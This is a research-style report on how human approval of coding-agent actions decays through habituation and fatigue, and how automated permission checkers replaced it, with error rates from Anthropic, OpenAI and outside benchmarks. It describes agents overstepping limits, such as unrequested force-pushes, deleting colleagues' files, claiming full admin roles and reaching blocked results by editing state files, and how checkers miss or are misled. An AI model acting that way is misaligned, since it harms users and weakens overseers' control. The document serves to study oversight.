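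A developer who answers a hundred prompts in a day sees more prompts than these students saw warnings in three weeks. The command changes each time, but the box and buttons stay the same, and people may recognise the box without reading the command. In support of this, Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which researchers changed the message after a rapid series of repeated dialogs, and only 14% of users recognised the change immediately. Anthropic's study posed a similar problem, because the vendor changed only the text of one prompt.

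### Automation that usually works

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked two groups of operators to detect failures in an automated system. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and varied for the other. After about 20 minutes, the operators with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency and presented the result as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance.

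When monitoring was the operators' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied. Constant reliability therefore impaired detection only when operators had something else to do. People who use coding agents are normally in that position, since they delegate work to be free for other things.

The result also suggests that a control can become harder to supervise as it becomes more consistent. Users get far fewer reminders that a permission checker can be wrong when its error rate is low and steady than when it is erratic. People may also base their trust on the wrong kind of case. A month of correct package installations is little evidence of how an agent will interpret an ambiguous instruction to delete something.

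The 20-minute figure deserves little weight here because the experiment concerned cockpit automation, whereas trust in a security tool develops over months, through incidents as well as quiet periods. The results of Parasuraman and colleagues also don't prove that the operators divided their attention badly, since watching a dependable machine less may have been sensible.

### When a check costs more than it saves

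A check is worth making only if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

chance of danger × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that a developer who reads carefully would catch half of the dangerous ones, and that a bad command wastes an hour of work. Reading a prompt then saves an average of 1/1,000 × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds, or 1.8 seconds. If reading it takes ten seconds, the developer loses about eight seconds on average each time she reads one carefully. If a bad command would waste 100 hours, reading the prompt saves an average of 180 seconds, far more than the ten it takes. She breaks even when a bad command would waste about five and a half hours.

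The result changes when other people bear the loss. Suppose the bad command wastes 100 hours, one of them the developer's and the other 99 her colleagues'. Checking then saves the whole team 180 seconds on average, but still saves her only 1.8. If she considers only her own time, she will skip a check that saves the team 18 times as much time as it takes. More training won't change that, because she hasn't misunderstood anything. Vance and colleagues list conscious decisions to ignore warnings among the reasons that warnings fail, and cite a 2009 paper by Herley on users' "rational rejection" of security advice.

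The calculation also shows how the other mechanisms can reinforce one another. A reviewer who correctly suspects that she would miss a problem anyway has less reason to look for it. If habituation cuts the developer's chance of catching a dangerous command from 50% to 5%, a check against a 100-hour loss is worth 18 seconds instead of 180. Against a ten-hour loss, its value falls from 18 seconds to 1.8, which is less than the ten seconds it takes.

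A user doesn't know how often prompts are dangerous and has to infer it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 will all be harmless. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 90%. A clean record of 1,000 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the rate is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, yet checking is worth a tenth as much at the lower rate. The largest losses, such as the release of customers' medical records, may also be impossible to measure sensibly in seconds of the user's time.

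This explanation is theoretical and doesn't establish that developers weigh trade-offs in this way. Someone who has weighed them and someone who has stopped noticing the prompts will both click "approve" after half a second. A redesigned prompt might help the person who has stopped noticing, but the other would need to bear more of the loss or have a quicker way to check.

### Skills that go unused

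The mechanisms described so far can take effect within minutes or weeks. Loss of skill is slower, and rest doesn't reverse it. People who let software do a task get less practice at it, and may eventually be unable to recognise the software's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues review studies of sustained AI use that report "deskilling", weaker analytical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. They also describe how experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some become "cognitively distant" from the code they review and struggle to fix even simple problems in it. Experts can also rely too much on an agent when working slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge they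 need to supervise the agent.

This evidence should be read cautiously because much of it describes shortcuts that people take while an AI system is available. A developer who doesn't check the code may still be able to check it. To show that she has lost the ability, researchers would have to test her without the system, before and after a long period of use, and compare her with similar people who had kept working by hand.

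The same problem affects a finding that Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence, in which people who used a language model to write essays had reduced brain connectivity. Someone who delegates part of an essay does less work, and a difference in brain activity during the task could simply reflect that.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues on silent defects is more directly relevant to review. Skilled programmers did better, which suggests that losing programming skill would make people worse supervisors. If agents eroded skills quickly, their heaviest users might be expected to have done worse, but the researchers detected no such difference. However, participants chose how much to use agents, and the experiment was small enough to miss such an effect.

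Some loss of skill may also be harmless. A developer who can no longer write a deployment script from memory can still review one competently if she understands what it will change. Losing that understanding would be more worrying. It is plausible that this happens with security decisions, but there is little measured evidence of it.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each additional prompt makes a reviewer less reliable, then asking her about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility with a simulation. In the simulation, an automated guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes. It allows the low-scoring actions and escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews she has already done:

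*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is her capacity, the number she can do before she begins to tire. Beyond that point, every review lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives these values:

| Reviews so far | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
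| 45 | 1 − 0.02 × 20 | 60% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

Turan applied the model to 125 actions. The simulation counts 83 of them as dangerous because he had labelled them as needing a person's approval or an outright block. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it, or if the guard escalates it and the tired reviewer approves it. Escalating fewer actions increases the first kind of error and reduces the second, so Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the smallest share of dangerous actions through.

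| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that passes at the best rate | Danger that passes when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer does 125 reviews if the guard escalates everything, about 60 of them at her minimum reliability. At the best escalation rate, she does 80 reviews, only about 15 of them at the minimum. The guard then allows some dangerous actions without her review, but she catches more of the ones she does review, so fewer get through overall.

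Turan assumed the curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and he states that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who becomes less reliable as her load grows. The percentages also depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions, two thirds of them dangerous, and on a guard that was poor at sorting them, so they aren't estimates of what would happen in a company.

The formula is still useful for working out when an extra prompt does harm. Suppose the guard adds one request at the start of a reviewer's long session. She reviews that request at full reliability, but every later request moves back one place. The resulting loss over the session adds up to 0.8 of a fully reliable review, the difference between her starting reliability of 100% and her final 20%. The extra prompt is therefore worthwhile only if its action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the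 average action that follows it.

More prompts reduce safety only if the control can identify which actions are safer than average. If it can't, every action is equally worth reviewing, and even a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer. The case for prompting less often therefore depends on both how well the control sorts actions and how quickly reviewers tire.

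Real reviewers would differ from the curve in several ways. In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The model is based on the number of reviews, not on time, so it leaves out the partial overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues observed. It also doesn't account for how rare dangerous prompts are. If rarity makes people miss more of them, then filling a session with harmless prompts makes a reviewer less reliable even before she tires, and she may never have the 25 reliable reviews that the model predicts.

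## How did automated approval replace human approval in coding agents?

Developers were already removing permission prompts before the makers of coding agents offered to automate the approvals. Claude Code used to require approval for every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that setting "purposefully conservative" and concedes that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Developers who wanted to do so had several ways to reduce the number of prompts.

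### How users removed the prompts

The easiest way for a developer to stop approving each action by hand is to choose "don't ask again" when a prompt appears. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide, that choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but for shell commands it carries over to later sessions in the same project folder. A shell command approved this way on a busy afternoon can therefore still run without a prompt when the developer reopens the project months later.

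She can also write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that names commands the agent may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only "npm test", which runs a project's tests, while a broad one might cover every command that begins with "python". Or she can start the agent in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all the prompts. The command-line option for this is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

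Anthropic has published figures on all of these, with the allow-rule count dating from June 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for a whole programming language, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, and if they are percentages of rule-writers, about a quarter of all active users did.

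The 62% is also hard to interpret because it counts people who once clicked "don't ask again" together with people who never see a prompt. All three figures are snapshots, so they show that each way of avoiding prompts was common, but not that the same people moved step by step from the first click to bypass mode. That progression is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

A rule that approves any command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because the agent can write and run a Python script that deletes files, reads passwords, uploads data or starts any other program. If the developer has no rule for "rm", the command that deletes files, Claude Code will ask her before it runs "rm" on a folder, but a two-line Python script can delete the same folder without a prompt. Even a narrow rule carries some risk, since "npm test" runs whatever the project's test files contain and the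 agent can usually edit those files.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed "codex exec --yolo", a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. The prompts were taking up users' time, and because these people work at a company that builds such agents, a lack of information about the risks is probably not the main explanation.

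Some companies looked for a middle ground between constant prompts and none. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles three of Anthropic's customers. At Garner Health, engineers curated lists of approved commands by hand. At Nuro, the engineer Kai Zhou began building a permission checker that sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but Zhou's prototype is still worth comparing with the commercial checkers, because it would have left roughly one action in ten to a person, far more than they do.

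### Did experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, a month before the company released its checker, provides the best evidence on how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, with no manual approval of any action, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

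Interruptions also rose with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that supervision changed form. New users approve each action in advance and so seldom need to stop the agent, whereas experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), fits this account. In about 400,000 sessions, people made some 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Developers may reasonably care more about what gets done than how. Fewer interventions can also mean the agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session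 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The same figures also support the more pessimistic view that supervision eroded. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and the news site The Decoder stressed in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that they don't intervene much more often than beginners. Some of the increase in interruptions may be substitution, because developers who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

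Counting interruptions per turn may also overstate how closely experienced users supervise the agent, if it does more in each of their turns. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. Expertise there meant knowledge of the task rather than time spent with Claude Code, so the figures can only illustrate the point. If less experienced users' turns averaged five actions and experienced users' turns twelve, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133.

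The reasons people gave for interrupting the agent matter more for security. Anthropic used a model to sort 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the published categories is about stopping a dangerous action, though the list is incomplete and "corrections" could include a few such cases. Most of these interruptions look like people managing the work, so they are little evidence of whether anyone would notice a leaked password.

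The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start. The researchers also note that the product defaulted to manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people gradually adjusting the settings to their preferences.

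Both readings are probably right, because people seem to have kept control of the direction of the work while giving up most of their control over individual commands. Stepping in late still counts as supervision if they can undo the mistake, and they usually can. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API looked irreversible, though these include many of the worst security failures. Watching live also becomes less realistic as turns get longer. The median turn was short enough to watch, at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

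### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic released its permission checker as part of a new setting called auto mode. Auto mode goes through its steps in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome.

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It refuses commands she has forbidden, asks about commands she wants to decide herself, and runs those on her allow-list. It suspends very broad allow-rules, such as the one for "python", because commands covered by them would otherwise never reach the checker. The rules return when she leaves auto mode.
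2. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder. The developer can inspect and reverse those edits through version control, the system that records a project's history. Some sensitive files, such as those that run code when a terminal opens, don't get this free pass.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
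4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Its main job is to release legitimate actions that the first stage stopped.
5. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

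Using two stages saves money without annoying users. Most actions clear the cheap first stage, so Anthropic pays for longer reasoning only on the rest. In its tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions. Adding the second cut this to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

When the developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", it lists the branches and then proposes to delete several from the team's server. No rule covers the deletion, and it isn't an edit inside the project folder, so it goes to the checker. The first stage flags it. The second stage compares the command with the developer's request and blocks it because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent can then delete only the local branches or ask the developer what she meant.

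Anthropic gives the checker the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, such as the text of a web page it has opened. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed. Leaving out the results protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a file or on a web page. A separate filter scans incoming material for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

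The checker doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its actions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results, the checker did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When Anthropic left those out and removed the user's messages too, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since restored some context. For example, Claude Code now reports to the checker whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

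The checker treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user can lift many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on a force-push, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The user can also add restrictions. If she writes "don't push", the checker blocks pushes, but it finds that restriction by rereading the conversation each time. If Claude Code condenses the history of a long session, the message can be lost, and the restriction will then no longer apply. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must always hold.

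The human role shrinks further in unattended runs, where nobody may be available to take over. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run if repeated blocks reached the limit. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action still didn't run, but the agent carried on working even if the run had no way to reach a person. An agent that keeps hitting blocks is either misconfigured or trying to do something it shouldn't, and in both cases somebody ought to look at it.

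Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described an agent's decision to stop and ask as an important kind of oversight, and had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A developer who switches to auto mode to avoid permission prompts also gets fewer of these questions. Some of the questions must have been unnecessary, but they were probably a better safeguard than the prompts, because the agent asks them when it is unsure what the developer wants.

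### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released its own permission checker, Auto-review, in April 2026. It depends much more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but cannot access the network. The computer enforces these limits, so they hold even when the agent makes a bad decision.

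A Codex agent needs no approval for work inside its sandbox, but it must ask before doing anything the sandbox forbids, such as downloading a file or editing another folder. It used to ask the user. With Auto-review on, it asks a second Codex agent whose only job is to approve or refuse such requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues say they kept the two roles apart because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle to get past.

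| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits in the project folder, and commands under narrow allow-rules | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Goes to the checker | Most other shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the checker can use | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages, the results of its actions and files the checker looks up |
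| After repeated blocks | The developer gets prompts again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The difference is clearest with a Python script. Codex can run one inside the sandbox without review, but the script can't send data anywhere because the network is off. In auto mode, the script goes to the checker first. If the checker approves it, the script can reach whatever the developer's account can reach, unless she has also turned on Claude Code's optional sandbox. Codex's sandbox handles the password leak better because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the leak. It does less to protect files inside the designated folder, which a script can wreck without needing permission to leave the sandbox.

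The companies also disagree about how much a checker should be able to see. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a third product, from the makers of the code editor Cursor. Its checker can open and search files before it decides, so it can read a script before allowing the command that runs it. Anthropic's checker can see a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text is part of the agent's actions, but by design it can't see a script that existed before the session. But a checker that reads files can read an attacker's instructions in them. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's checker into approving commands, and say they don't expect a system of this kind to give firm guarantees.

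### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from its use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the checker, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The proportions vary with the task and the settings.

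Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests instead of three. This 240-fold difference is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would interrupt its user about twice a week instead of 72 times a day.

This is a clear improvement for those three requests. The user sees each one only because a checker has already found something wrong with it, and someone who gets two prompts a week is unlikely to develop approval fatigue. The problem is the 713 approvals, because the user is not told when the checker wrongly allows an action. The checker's approval rate of about 99% is weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes, as is the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users.

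Cursor's checker is somewhat less permissive. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One of Nuro's overnight runs lasted from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nobody could have clicked through its prompts, so the realistic options were a checker, bypass mode or not doing the work overnight.

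### From option to default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of using Claude Code in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
| May and June | Available on the Pro plan, and as an opt-in through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
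| 25 to 28 September | Default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Planned start of its rollout as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

On 29 September, Anthropic went further and made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, mainly those through other companies' cloud services, but it reversed this on 16 October. These runs now start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. In its changelog, Anthropic gave no reason for the reversal.

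In late November, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions still started in auto mode by default on every plan and provider, and no later change had been documented by early December. However, administrators can disable auto mode, some older models don't support it, and organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law start in manual mode.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that, in March, an administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone on a team could use it. By November it was on by default, so it also affected people who had never considered whether to use it. If something goes wrong, an organisation that had to approve auto mode can find the person who accepted the risk and ask why, but one that received it by default may have no such person. A new user's agreement may consist of a notice at the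 top of her first session.

The change of default also widened the group the checker was for. Anthropic's engineers originally wrote that it was meant for people who were already skipping the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. For people in bypass mode, almost any competent checker is an improvement. But the new default doesn't automatically move them, because they have chosen a setting or start-up option that overrides it. At most, Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch. It does switch people without asking if they had left the settings alone and were still answering prompts.

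Some developers are safer as a result. A developer with an allow-rule for "python" had been letting those commands run unseen, and auto mode suspends her rule and sends them to the checker. Someone who approved every prompt by reflex probably gains too, given how badly Anthropic's testers did. A careful reviewer who had never touched the settings because the old default suited her may be worse off. She can switch back with one keypress, but she has to notice the change and know that she can. Under the old default, developers were encouraged to switch to auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an extra answer that Claude Code adds to the prompt for many shell commands, which approves the command and turns on auto mode. Developers are therefore offered a way to stop reviewing when reviewing is most irritating, while auto mode shows few prompts that could offer a way back.

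Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some do. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Zhou does the same before his agent posts comments on a colleague's code. Both have to remember to switch. Developers who forgot to change the old default wasted time on unnecessary prompts, but those who forget to change the new one can alter a live system without reviewing any of the commands.

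## Does outperforming human reviewers make a control safe?

A control outperforms human reviewers if it lets through less harm than they would, but it is safe enough for a job only if the people who depend on it can bear the harm that still gets through. A permission checker can easily be better than the reviewers it replaced without being safe enough, especially when those reviewers had stopped reading the requests.

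### The case for automated approval

People who favour automated approval compare it with how developers actually behaved. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated checker caught 89%. Prompts also give no protection when they annoy people into switching them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with them off.

A checker also works as well at midnight as at nine in the morning. Its makers can run it on thousands of test cases, find a weakness and correct it for every user at once, which no employer can do with its developers. In adversarial tests that Anthropic commissioned, the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after a round of fixes, and none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded.

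The checker has also stopped some serious mistakes. One of Anthropic's own agents tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Another needed only to read billing records but tried to use a role with full administrative control. A developer answering her ninetieth approval prompt might well have allowed either action.

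Anthropic's Cat Wu defended auto mode at a conference shortly before it became the default, arguing that for prompt injection and data leaks "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes her, has long criticized agent security but accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had made a similar argument months earlier, but it compared the checker with no checks at all, because many users had chosen to work that way.

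This is a convincing argument for replacing prompts that nobody reads, but it provides much less information about how often the checker fails or how bad the failures are.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured harm, from 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 7 for damage to a live system such as deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

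Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. These users were doing their own work, which partly addresses the objection that the paid testers had no stake in the code.

However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had a million sessions, 240 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 3,800 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report the number of total or flagged sessions in either mode. The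 percentages could also understate the checker's advantage, because auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, which would make its advantage per action larger than its advantage per session.

Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode. Since March, Anthropic had advised users to keep reviewing by hand when they worked on important infrastructure. Those who followed this advice moved dangerous work into the manual group, which would raise that group's rate of production-level harm even if they reviewed well.

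Grading by a model adds further uncertainty. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the checker, it will overlook some of what the checker let through. It may also misjudge consent. A developer who understands the risk and approves a deletion that the agent suggested has authorised it without having asked for it, so some of the 6.3% may be risks that people knowingly accepted.

I would expect most of the gap to survive a better study, given how poorly the testers did, but that is a guess.

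The comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode was much more dangerous than manual approval for the people who chose it. It can't show that switching a particular developer from approval prompts to an automated checker would cut serious harm by 60%, and it doesn't give the rate of serious harm in ordinary sessions.

### The makers' error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured their checkers on collections of dangerous actions. Anthropic's figures date from March 2026 and OpenAI's from April.

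| Test cases | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 83% | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. OpenAI's checker approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved.

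Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those agents were really trying to solve a user's problem. It is also the least precise figure, since about nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

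In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push. The checker identifies the danger but treats the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

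OpenAI's 99.3% catch rate covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They explain that the checker allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the catch rate then depends a good deal on where someone draws the line between dangerous and merely undesirable actions.

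### Actions that break an unstated rule

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request has a clear purpose but leaves the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear.

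Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. One reason was that 93 of the 253 changes the agents made were edits inside the project folder, which the checker doesn't review. When agents lacked the command-line tool for a job, they often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A real workplace would normally have the tool, so the test may exaggerate this problem. But on the 160 actions the checker did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

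Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why. In a study from November, they gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and recorded every action and ruling. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything that the benchmark's reference answer didn't allow the agent to change.

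Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised actions, respectively. A checker that blocked 30% of actions at random would miss 70% of the out-of-scope actions and block 30% of the authorised ones, and these two rates would add up to 100% whatever share it blocked. For these three products, the rates add up to 91%, 103% and 111%, so the checkers did about as well as chance.

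The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules like this one, which appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands.

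Replacing the checkers with stronger models from the same companies didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from other tasks, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134. These results are compatible with Trębacz and colleagues' earlier finding that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and users' intentions, because even a very capable model can't reliably guess an unwritten rule.

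Facts about the targets didn't help by themselves either. Across ten model settings, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% when the output of earlier commands was added, and 59% when each target's owner and status were added too. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help without a rule that colleagues' files are off limits.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, or which branches it had to leave alone. They had the checkers review the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

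| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because making a checker stricter or more lenient normally reduces one kind and increases the other.

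Some of the remaining misses were job cancellations in which the command gave only the job's number and the checker had no information about whose job it was. The ten model settings missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rules but not the output of earlier commands, and 4% when they had both.

Codex had a different problem. Its checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is, but it approved some actions despite giving them a low authorisation rating. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

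The agents themselves showed the clearest improvement. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a consistent earlier result from Qu, Zhang and colleagues' *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), in which removing an explicit statement of scope raised the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

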